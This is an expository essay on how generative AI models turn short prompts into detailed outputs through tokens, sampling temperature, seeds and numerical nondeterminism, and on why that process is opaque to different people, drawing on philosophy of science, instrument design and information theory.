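# Why the path from a short instruction to a detailed output is hard to plan or trace in very large AI models

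## How a large model turns a short instruction into a detailed output

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or actions in response to an input. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes such a model as a learned probability distribution from which a user can draw samples. For a given input, the program returns one of the many outputs that the distribution makes likely. The input, called a prompt, is often only a sentence or two, while the output may run to thousands of words or millions of pixels and contain very little that the prompt mentioned. Each step the program takes from prompt to output is simple. The question is whether anyone can plan the whole path before the program runs, or trace it afterwards.

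The prompt "Write a thousand-word story about a bus driver who finds a locked suitcase on her last run and opens it" has 20 words. It leaves open the driver's name, city and past, as well as the contents of the suitcase. Such a prompt is a coarse input, meaning that it leaves most details of the output unspecified. The story is a fine-grained output because it consists of many separate choices, made one word at a time.

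The same thing happens with actions. Suppose someone tells a robot arm to "put the cup on the top shelf." The arm has seven joints, and a model sets a new position for each joint ten times a second. If the job takes thirty seconds, the model turns seven words into 2,100 numbers that the speaker didn't choose.

### From the prompt to a score for every token

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a page of documentation for programmers, gives the example "ChatGPT is great!", which becomes the six tokens "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to 75 English words. By that rule, the bus driver prompt is about 27 tokens long and the story about 1,330, so the model produces roughly fifty tokens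 for each token in the prompt.

The model then processes the tokens using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed when people use the model. A large model has many billions of them. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal paper, describes how the program copies the input into the first layer of a network, uses the weights to compute the effect on the second layer, and continues until it has computed the last. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass. It consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple functions, repeated an enormous number of times.

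During a forward pass, information from the beginning of the prompt reaches the end through attention, in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, work through a toy example with the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". At "please", 44 percent of the weight goes to "order", 31 percent to "refund" and 25 percent to "please" itself. Real models repeat this over many layers. After those layers, the numbers at the last token of the bus driver prompt can contain information from "locked", "suitcase" and "last run".

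Out of those numbers comes a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Training has given every entry $i$ its own list of numbers $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$. If $h$ is the list of numbers at the final position, the score is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i,$$

which is large when the two lists line up well. In the toy case, where the model serves a customer support desk and the vocabulary has shrunk to four entries, "look up the order" scores 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0.

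### Choosing one token, and then the next

Scores are not yet probabilities. A standard formula, the softmax, makes them positive and scales them to add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours high scores over low ones. Here are the four toy scores at three temperatures, as Hydari and Iqbal compute them:

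| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The model's scores are the same in every column. Only the temperature differs, and that alone raises the chance of a refusal from one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. At a temperature of zero, programs by convention always pick the top-scoring token instead of sampling at random, which engineers call greedy decoding.

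At temperatures above zero, the program samples a token at random according to the probabilities. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number between 0 and 1, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. At temperature 1.0, the number 0.70 selects "escalate the case", whose stretch runs from 0.637 to 0.839. At temperature 0.5, the same number selects "look up the order".

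The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends only on a starting number called the seed. Reusing the seed produces the same series of draws.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, allows temperatures from 0 to 2, but users of the newest models often can't set the temperature. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that OpenAI rejects a temperature setting for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. OpenRouter says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. Presumably the companies now set the value themselves.

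So far the program has produced a single token. It appends that token to the text and runs the forward pass again on the longer text, repeating this about 1,330 times for the story. Generation stops when the model reaches a natural end or a length limit. Many current models first generate reasoning tokens, which the user may never see but which OpenAI counts as output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a limit of 128,000 output tokens, or about 96,000 words if none are used for reasoning.

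Because each token joins the input for the next, one draw can change everything after it. If a draw puts letters in the suitcase instead of money, every later forward pass runs on a text that contains letters. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible sequences of twenty tokens. For a text as long as the story, the count has more than 6,000 digits. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability, but the number of readable ones is still vast.

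### Images, sound and movements

Many image models build the whole picture at once and improve it in rounds. A diffusion model starts from a grid of random values that looks like television static. A network uses the grid and the prompt to estimate which part of the values is noise. The program removes some of that noise and repeats the process, often dozens of times. Broad layout tends to emerge in the early rounds and texture in the late ones. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (2024) likens the intermediate state to a noisy sketch that the system gradually completes. The seed determines the initial static, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds.

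*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes music generators that predict audio token by token, others that refine noise, and hybrids in which a language model drafts a coarse structure and a diffusion model (or a close relative of one) fills in the sound. The hybrids generate an intermediate plan from the instruction before they generate the audio.

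All of these are decision-making models in the sense that each settles on one option where the instruction allowed several. In the story, the options are tokens. In a picture, they are the possible contents of a region, although the network adjusts all the pixels together rather than sampling each one separately. A chess model can score legal moves much as a language model scores tokens, and the robot's model settles the angle of an elbow. "Decision" here does not imply deliberation. Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing a network that tries several lines of thought at random and keeps one, because a standard forward pass applies the same layers in the same order every time, and the random sampling happens afterwards.

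Some of these choices matter much more than others. The color of the driver's coat changes little, but when software reads the model's text as a command, a few tokens can determine whether it looks up a customer's order or escalates the dispute, or whether a database query covers only active customers or pending ones too. Hydari and Iqbal describe such systems as two nested loops. The inner loop produces tokens. The outer loop turns the finished text into an action, observes the result, and feeds that observation back in as new input. The robot arm works the same way, with a camera supplying the observations. If the cup slips, the next image shows it, and the later movements change.

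### The mapping as a formula

The whole procedure fits on one line:

**output = f(weights, prompt, seed)**

The rule *f* maps input to output by running the forward pass, converting scores to probabilities at a given temperature, drawing a token, appending it, and repeating. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) write it almost the same way, as a function of prompt and seed, omitting the weights because they stay constant after training. They also note that a pseudo-random generator is a deterministic algorithm, so the whole model is a deterministic machine even when its output looks random.

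The weights supply all the general knowledge, such as grammar, how short stories usually go, what people tend to keep in locked suitcases, and how an arm approaches a shelf. The weights are the same for every user, and the person writing the prompt had no influence on them.

The prompt is the only term that carries what this particular person wants. *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and language models write prompts for image generators, formally assumes that the image model receives only the prompt. If the person pictures the bus driver as her aunt, the story won't include the aunt unless the prompt mentions her. In a deployed product, though, "prompt" has to cover everything that enters the model, which is often much more than the user typed. It can include the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the results of earlier actions.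 For the robot, it includes the camera images.

The seed selects one output from those that the weights and the prompt make likely, but it contains no information about the bus driver. In Wan and Mei's account, it affects both the content and the length of the output.

In theory, two copies of a model given the same text and the same seed produce the same output. They compute the same probabilities, and the seed gives them the same random draw, so they pick the same token. Their texts therefore still match at the next step, and so on to the end. In practice, commercial services don't reliably achieve this. OpenAI offers a seed setting but promises only a "best effort" at repeatable results.

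*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The test used temperature zero, which removes random sampling, so every answer should have been the same. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City", and the texts diverged from there.

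The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise traces diverging answers at temperature zero to limited numerical precision. A rounding difference is tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

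After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version with an average slowdown of about 34 percent, which also makes runs repeatable above temperature zero by giving each request a seed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this work that exact repetition is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

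That seems right for the model itself. Chance therefore cannot be the main reason the mapping is hard to plan or trace, because engineers can fix the random seed. For the robot, fixing the seed is not enough, because the cup can still move. Repeating the robot's movements also requires repeating all of its camera input.

### Four questions

The initiator, a person or another program, gives the instruction that starts the generation. The recipient sees or hears the output, or is affected by the decision it contains. They may be the same person, as when someone asks for a story and reads it herself. Often they are different, as when a company sets up a support desk and a customer learns from it that her refund has gone to a supervisor. There are therefore four questions, namely whether each of them can plan the path to the output before the run and whether each can trace it afterward.

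1. Before the run, can the initiator work out what a prompt will yield, or find a prompt that will yield what she has in mind?
2. After the run, can the initiator find out why the suitcase held letters, and whether that came from her words, the weights or a draw?
3. Before the run, can the recipient know what to expect, for instance where the arm will swing if he is standing next to it?
4. After the run, can the recipient work back from the story, the picture or the refund decision to the instruction and the process behind it?

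Different people have access to different parts of what determines a model's output. The person who writes the instruction knows what she typed, but may not know what the operator added to it, and she rarely sees the random seed. The company that runs a commercial model holds the weights and could record the instruction, the additions and the seed. A recipient may have only the output. Transparency, the degree to which a person can grasp how input leads to output, therefore depends on who that person is.

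## What it means for a process to be transparent, and to whom

Philosophers of science were debating opaque computation before AI models could write a story on request. Their standard case was the computer simulation, in which a scientist writes down equations or rules for a system such as the atmosphere, and a machine works out the consequences with far more arithmetic than she could check. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave a definition of opacity that later writers often return to. Slightly reworded, it is that a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if there is at least one epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t.

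An element is "epistemically relevant" if, roughly, it matters to whether X can justify or understand the result. Humphreys says the details depend on the kind of process, and he gives the example of a mathematical proof. One mathematician may consider a step necessary to the justification, while another finds it so trivial that she would leave it out. So whether a process is opaque to someone depends on both what that person knows and what they need to know.

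Humphreys also defines a stronger form of opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Ordinary opacity can end when X learns more. For example, a customer may not know that a company has instructed its support model to escalate every large refund, but someone can tell her. Telling X more can't remove essential opacity, so its definition omits the time t. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

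This is a strict standard. A single missing element makes a process opaque, so nearly every process, including the working of a refrigerator, is opaque to nearly everybody. Humphreys remarks that readers who want partial and full versions can construct them for themselves. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects instead that the definition is too narrow. He starts from the idea that an opaque method tends to resist both knowledge and understanding. Adding understanding is important because someone could know every step of a long calculation and still have no idea why it came out as it did.

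Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the concept to language models and adds that a process is opaque when the decision-maker or responsible agent can't survey its steps in a timely manner. This addition seems sensible, because if an engineer needs three weeks to reconstruct why the support model escalated a refund, the process is still opaque to the supervisor who has to answer the customer today. Schliesser writes that neither users nor engineers can currently survey a language model's steps in real time, and he doubts that they could always do so afterwards.

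### What there is to know about a program

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that a person who can't know everything about a program may still know the part she needs. Creel therefore considers it premature for scientists to stop insisting on transparency where opacity persists and to improve their models by trial and error instead, as Humphreys had recommended in an earlier book. Creel distinguishes three forms that this partial knowledge can take.

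Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Climate modellers can lose it by adding kludges, which are local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. After enough kludges, the program may no longer run quite the algorithm described in its documentation.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Creel describes cosmologists who already knew what two standard software packages were supposed to compute. When they implemented the same model with both packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed.

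Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, with particular data on particular hardware. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and a scientist could not discover this by studying only the algorithm and the code.

Creel argues that each form can occur without the others, and language models are an example. Engineers know exactly how the program computes scores, draws a token and appends it, but this is not the same as knowing the algorithm behind the bus driver story. Creel points out that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. People wrote only the first. Functional transparency is missing for the second, which is spread across the weights and makes letters a likely thing to find in a suitcase.

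A process can lack run transparency even when it is transparent in other ways. Studying the weights would not have revealed why Thinking Machines Lab got different answers about Richard Feynman at temperature zero. An engineer who knows how the server batched the requests can explain the difference, but may still not know why the model gave two names for Feynman's birthplace almost equal scores.

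Creel limits the analysis to skilled people with full access. Most people who deal with a model have neither the skill nor the access, and Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) covers them too. Burrell identifies three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state hides how its system works. The second is technical illiteracy, where people can't read the code. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts enormous numbers of quantities at once, and the way people reason. Schliesser's *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies this mismatch as a variant of Humphreys's opacity.

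Disclosure removes secrecy, and education or hiring an expert overcomes illiteracy, but neither does much about the mismatch. The refund customer faces all three obstacles, while an engineer at the company that trained the model faces only the mismatch.

People also want to know different things about a system. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) borrows a framework from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated three levels of explanation for a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out the procedure. One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register. It adds up prices, and addition is the right operation partly because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the items arrive. The register adds digit by digit and carries, using gears in an old machine and chips in a new one. A repairer needs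 a description of the gears, but it wouldn't help a shopper who suspects an overcharge.

Zednik argues that different stakeholders need different knowledge, and that Marr's levels help identify who needs what. The customer wants to know what about her case led the model to escalate it to a supervisor. An engineer who has to stop the model from escalating harmless cases wants to know which part of the procedure to change, so a good answer for the customer could be useless to the engineer, and vice versa.

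### The player and the audience

Designers of electronic musical instruments faced a version of this problem a generation ago. Physics determines how a violinist's movement becomes a sound, but the designer of an electronic instrument can connect any movement to any sound and has to choose how. Designers call this connection a mapping. In *Mapping transparency through metaphor*, Fels, Gadd and Mulder (2002) define a mapping's transparency as how close the input and output feel to the people involved, and they consider it separately for the player and the audience. They give each an axis from 0 (opaque) to 1 (transparent), and expect an instrument to be expressive only if it scores high on both.

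The player's axis depends on knowing what effect a movement will have and having the physical skill to make it, so exposure and practice both help her. The listener's axis depends only on a rough understanding of how the instrument works, which he usually gets from his culture's stock of common knowledge, which Fels and colleagues call the literature.

The axes divide the possible instruments into four quadrants. The violin is transparent to both player and audience. The connection between gesture and sound is so familiar that someone who hears a recording of a furious passage can picture the player's bowing. A synthesizer keyboard set to percussion sounds is opaque to both. On a piano, pitch rises from left to right, but drums and cymbals have no such order, so their places on the keys are more or less arbitrary. The Very Nervous System, an installation, is also opaque to both. A camera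 films a person moving, and a computer breaks the video signal down into frequencies and uses them to set musical parameters. Fels and colleagues consider this too complex for player or audience to follow.

Designers who try to improve an opaque instrument tend to end up in one of the two mixed quadrants. Simplifying the instrument may help the audience understand it without making it any easier to play. Adding attractive functions will persuade some players to take the trouble to learn it, but won't help the audience understand how it works.

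Transparency here has little to do with complexity. The physics of a bowed string is complicated, but the violin counts as transparent. The percussion keyboard counts as opaque, although a list of its keys and their sounds would fit on a card. By Humphreys's definition, there is hardly anything about the keyboard for a player to be ignorant of, and she could remove the opacity by reading the card, though she would still have to practise.

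In a text-to-image model, the person who writes the prompt is the player and the person who looks at the picture is the audience. If the player asks for a bus driver opening a suitcase, she can be fairly sure of getting both, but she can't foresee the face, the light or the lining of the case. These all change with a new seed, whereas a violinist who repeats a stroke gets nearly the same note. The viewer is usually worse off. A concert audience can watch the bow, but the viewer doesn't see the prompt, and even if he did, he couldn't tell from it where the face came from. For a beginner, the model therefore belongs with the instruments that are opaque to both player and audience. With practice it becomes more transparent to the player, but not to the audience.

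A written prompt does have one advantage over the Very Nervous System, which is that it comes with a familiar metaphor, giving instructions to an illustrator. Fels and colleagues recommend metaphor as a way to connect a new device to things people already know. But metaphors tend to work only in part. Sound Sculpting, one of the devices they discuss, lets a player shape a sound by shaping a virtual object like clay. The clay metaphor works for placing the sound in space but fails for the synthesizer's less intuitive settings. The illustrator metaphor likewise works for subject and mood but fails where a human illustrator would have stopped to ask a question. A single transparency score for each person is too crude here, since the same prompt can be transparent about the suitcase and opaque about everything behind it.

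### Is "mapping" the right picture?

*On mapping as a technoscientific practice in digital musical instruments* (McPherson, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) argues that instrument designers have come to rely too much on the idea of mapping. The paper would still keep the idea, and compares it to simplifications that engineers use every day, which do no harm until someone mistakes them for the way the world works.

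One of their objections concerns what designers map. Pitch, loudness and the start of a note began as descriptions of existing music. Designers turn these descriptions into controls and then forget that somebody chose them. Similarly, image models learn from captions that people wrote for finished pictures, and are then given the same sort of words as instructions for making new ones.

They also object to the picture of an arrow from a point in a space of gestures to a point in a space of sounds. When a violinist starts a stroke, the string goes through a complicated transition lasting tens of milliseconds, too fast for her to control consciously, and a diagram of a single instant leaves this out. Influence runs in both directions between player and instrument. In a drum roll, energy passes back and forth between the drum and the hand, and the drummer controls the speed by changing how stiffly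 she holds the stick. Instruments also change what their players want to play.

How much of this applies to generative models depends on the time span, and very little applies within a single run. McPherson and colleagues themselves note that digital processors work in one direction by design. The weights stay fixed during the run, and the output is a mathematical function of the prompt, weights and seed.

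The criticism is stronger when someone works with a model for an afternoon. Suppose she asks for a bus at night, gets a picture in which it happens to be raining, likes the rain and asks for more of it. The model's output has now partly shaped what she wants, so there is no fixed intention against which to measure how well she can foresee the output. Chadabe (2002) argued in *The Limitations of Mapping as a Structural Descriptive in Electronic Instruments* that mapping suits instruments modelled on acoustic ones but is less useful where algorithms generate control information themselves. An image model is an extreme case of this, because the program determines most of what a painter would choose by hand.

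### Two people who know the model well

An engineer might have the prompt, the seed and access to every weight of the model that wrote the bus driver story. Under Humphreys's definition, whether the process is transparent to her depends on which elements are relevant. If they are the individual multiplications, she can look up any one of them, but there are far too many to go through in a lifetime, so the process is essentially opaque to her. If the relevant element is the reason why letters scored higher than money, no entry in the file of weights records it.

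Creel discusses almost exactly this case. Given the input and the weights of a network, at least a smaller one, a person could trace each neuron's response and work out how the network will classify an image. She still wouldn't know how much each neuron contributed, or why the network got the answer right. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford warn more generally against equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Under the scheme for musical instruments, the engineer's reading hardly counts as transparency, because someone could read weights for a year and be no better at getting the picture she wants.

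A retoucher who has used one image model every day for a year may know which phrases give soft light and which requests usually go wrong without knowing what a weight is. The process is opaque to her by Humphreys's definition, and she has none of Creel's three forms of transparency. But it is fairly transparent to her by the standard of Fels and colleagues, who measure familiarity and skill on the player's side, both of which a violinist can have without knowing acoustics.

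The definitions disagree because Humphreys and Creel are interested in what happens between input and output, while the instrument designers care whether a person can connect the two. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes a related ambiguity throughout the debate. Some writers treat opacity as a property of an AI system, while others use it to describe the situation of the people who deal with the system.

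Whether the retoucher's kind of knowledge is enough depends on what the picture is for. Humphreys mentions an old dispute over whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to know that its display corresponds to something real. If the retoucher wants an attractive sky, she can judge the result by looking at it. A doctor reading a scan that a model has sharpened can't rely on looking alone, because an invented shadow can look just like a real one. The retoucher's knowledge also comes from practice with a particular model, which the company may replace overnight, whereas her violin will stay the same.

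So knowledge that helps someone plan an output may not help them trace how it was produced. The retoucher can often predict what a prompt will give her but can't find out why. The engineer has everything she needs to investigate, but she might be worse than the retoucher at predicting the next picture.

### Are people any more transparent?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that the opacity of algorithms deserves so much concern. They review evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems, and suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent other people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs and rejects this argument. Its premises are that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones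 and that, if so, the concern that AI decision-makers should be more transparent is mistaken.

The suspicion about overestimates has some support. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans make decisions. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, also grants that human minds are often opaque to each other, and in some respects to themselves.

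This argument has some force as a claim about what regulators can fairly demand, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can trace a model's output. A model is no easier to trace because a judge's reasons are also obscure. The second premise is also open to question. Even if a doctor and a model are equally opaque, a patient can reasonably want more transparency from both, and may settle for getting it from whichever is easier to improve. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further, giving two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard than people in certain kinds of situation.

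The first premise does not specify to whom the decision-maker is transparent. A model is in one respect much more open than a clerk to an engineer with full access, who can restore the seed, change one sentence in the customer's complaint and run the case again. Nobody can do that with a clerk who remembers the original complaint. The customer, however, may well find the clerk easier to read. She has spent her life among people and knows roughly how tired or irritable ones behave, which helps her interpret a clerk's refusal. She has no comparable experience with models, and she may learn very little from a model's fluent apology about what produced the refusal.

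## Where the detail comes from that the prompt does not specify

The bus driver prompt doesn't mention letters, so if the suitcase turns out to be full of them, they must have come from one of two other sources.

1. The output depends only on the weights, the prompt and the seed, once engineers have dealt with rounding.
2. The rule that combines them is the same for every request and contains nothing about suitcases.
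3. The prompt fits a suitcase full of money just as well as a suitcase full of letters.

So the choice of letters came from the weights or the seed. The word "locked" in the prompt may well have made letters more likely, but only because the weights link locked things with secrets. The argument covers only details that could have turned out differently under the same prompt. It doesn't cover the height of the robot arm's shelf, which comes from the room through camera images that count as part of the prompt.

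Information theory turns the argument into an inequality. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *The Complexity of Things* (2012) compares two strings of 50 binary digits, one that alternates between 1 and 0 and one without an obvious pattern. Coin tosses are equally likely to produce either, but a much shorter program can print the alternating one. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can reproduce the story by running the model, so together they amount to a description of it. The shortest description can't be longer than that:

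$$K(\text{output}) \le |\text{weights}| + |\text{prompt}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

The bars stand for length in bits, and the constant *c* covers the code that runs the model.

This bound becomes useful when we treat the model's weights and code as given, which we can do because all users of the model share them. The prompt, the seed and a small constant are then enough to single out the story from everything else the model could have written. Counting the weights would make the bound nearly useless, because 100 billion weights of 16 bits each take up 1.6 trillion bits, whereas a program that simply contained the whole story would need about 20,000.

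### The story in bits

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so each token takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits to specify, and the seed has 64 bits. The prompt's 27 tokens then take 421 bits, and the story's 1,330 tokens take about 20,760. Together, the prompt and seed have about 2.3 percent as many bits as the story.

This count overstates the information in both texts, because it treats gibberish as possible at every step. A tighter count assumes that ordinary English carries about one bit per character, a common rough estimate, and that a word takes six characters including the space. The story then has about 6,000 bits and the prompt about 100. The seed still has 64, since random digits don't compress. Together, the prompt and seed now equal just under 3 percent of the story's total. On either count, nearly everything in the story that a reader couldn't have guessed in advance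 has to come from the weights.

Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, reaches a similar ratio by counting choices. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred. The program has to make the rest. Chiang thinks it can do so by averaging what other writers have chosen, which gives bland text, or by imitating one writer, which gives derivative text. His count treats all words as equal, but some words carry more bits of information than others. The word "time" adds almost none after "once upon a", while "letters" rules out alternatives such as money or a passport.

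### Oatmeal

In *Endless Forms Most Similar*, Kreminski (2025), who works at Santa Clara University and the image-generator company Midjourney, calls the low ratio of human decisions to output length the "dearth of the author". Writing 1,500 words used to take at least roughly 1,500 decisions, slightly fewer where grammar forced a word and usually many more for plot, tone and argument. A writer had to decide what to add to make a text longer. With a model, she can lengthen it without making those decisions, so a smaller share of the details reflects her intentions. Kreminski predicts that people who give the same model similar short prompts will get similar results, and that the results will be more similar the longer the output is relative to the prompt.

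The prediction draws on an older complaint about video games, where programs generate levels, weapons and landscapes. Kate Compton compared such programs to a machine that makes 10,000 bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl has its oats in different positions, and nobody cares. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, put some mathematics behind this. They take a generator *G* that accepts inputs of a fixed length and turns each one into a different output. If *N* is the number of possible outputs and *K\** is the complexity of the most complex one, then

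$$\log_2 N \le K^* \le |G| + \log_2 N.$$

The upper bound holds because the generator's code plus the right input is always a description of the output. The lower bound holds because *N* different outputs need *N* different descriptions, and there are too few short descriptions to cover them all.

Marketing for the game *Borderlands 3* advertised over a billion guns, but it takes only 30 bits to pick one out of a billion. Any detail in a gun beyond what 30 bits can account for comes from the generator's code, which all the guns share. Rabii and Cook treat the length of that code as a measure of how much knowledge about guns the designer wrote into it. Generating more guns doesn't add to that knowledge.

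Kreminski carries this over to large models by splitting the generator into a fixed part, the model, and a variable part, the prompt. This is sound, but the inequality alone doesn't show that the outputs will be alike. The two bounds are fairly close together for a game generator with a few thousand lines of code, but so far apart for a model with trillions of bits of weights that they exclude very little. The input's length also limits only how many outputs there can be, not how different they are, so the mathematics allows one seed to produce a ghost story and the next a courtroom drama in verse.

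The argument that prompts with few bits of information lead to similar stories also needs the premise that models respond to similar inputs with similar outputs and mostly pick likely options. Kreminski asserts this premise, but experiments have to settle it because it is a claim about what training produces.

### Is the seed negligible?

Kreminski argues in a footnote that the seed has "negligible net influence" on the analysis because it adds only a few bits to the input, about the same number in every run. That seems right for comparing users, since no user's seed contains more of their intentions than another's.

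Dismissing the seed as unimportant seems wrong for anyone who wants to control a particular story. On the tighter count above, the seed is almost two thirds the size of the prompt, and its 64 bits allow for 18 quintillion different runs. A single draw can replace the letters with money. Kreminski also warns, in a later passage of the same article on making models more varied, that variety drawn from the seed may reduce the user's control.

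To a user who doesn't know the 64-bit seed, the output seems to depend on more than 64 bits of chance. The pseudo-random generator expands the seed into 1,330 draws, which she can predict no better than dice rolls. In the support desk example, which has four possible next steps, a draw at temperature 1.0 carries about 1.4 bits of uncertainty, and one at temperature 0.5 carries about half that. If the draws in the story averaged one bit each, she would face 1,330 bits of apparent chance after typing a 100-bit prompt.

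*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) offers a way to express this as a percentage. It defines the human contribution as

$$\phi = \frac{I(x,y)}{I(y)},$$

where *I(y)* is how surprising the output *y* is under the model's probabilities, in bits, and *I(x,y)* is how much of that surprise disappears for someone who knows the human input *x*. A 100-bit prompt can't remove more than 100 bits of surprise. With 1,330 bits left over, the human contribution to the story is at most 100 out of 1,430, or 7 percent. The remaining 93 percent is chance, and the weights don't appear in the sum at all. If the model put letters in every suitcase it ever described, the letters would surprise nobody and would drop out of both halves of the fraction. So this measure compares the user with the dice, whereas Kreminski compares her with the model.

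A user can learn from experience which details the model's weights favor, but not which ones a new random seed will produce. Suppose she runs the same story prompt thirty times and the driver is called Maria in 28 of the stories. She now knows that the model favors the name, and she can forbid it if she dislikes it. If the suitcase contains letters in 18 of the stories, she can estimate the odds but can't predict what the next suitcase will contain. Reusing a seed doesn't help much, because with the same prompt it only reproduces a story she has already read. If she changes the prompt, the probabilities shift and the same random draws can select different tokens.

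Rabii and Cook point out that players learn the patterns in generated content, and that designers sometimes keep a generator small so that players can predict it. The retoucher has likewise learned which phrases give soft light, but she has had no chance to learn where the next cloud will be.

### How much repeats

If the weights supply most of the detail, much of it should recur across random seeds. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They had each of 25 models answer each request 50 times at temperature 1.0. They then converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors' directions were, with 1 meaning identical. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity among one model's 50 answers to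 the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers from the whole pool, which came from about eight models on average. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers formed two groups in a two-dimensional plot, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

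Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers look more dramatic than they are. Answers to unrelated requests share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar. The revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated answers aren't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The lower end of the similarity between models is therefore about what one would expect if the models had different ideas. Some of the effect remains under this stricter test, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often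 as the pairs with different ideas.

The evidence did not support the weaver as a second group of metaphors. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent used the river, and the other metaphors were many but individually rare, including sculptors, pickpockets, fires and glaciers. The shares overlap because some models gave several metaphors in one answer. In the answers obtained from Jiang and colleagues, which came from 43 models, 90.2 percent used the river and 3.3 percent used any metaphor related to weaving.

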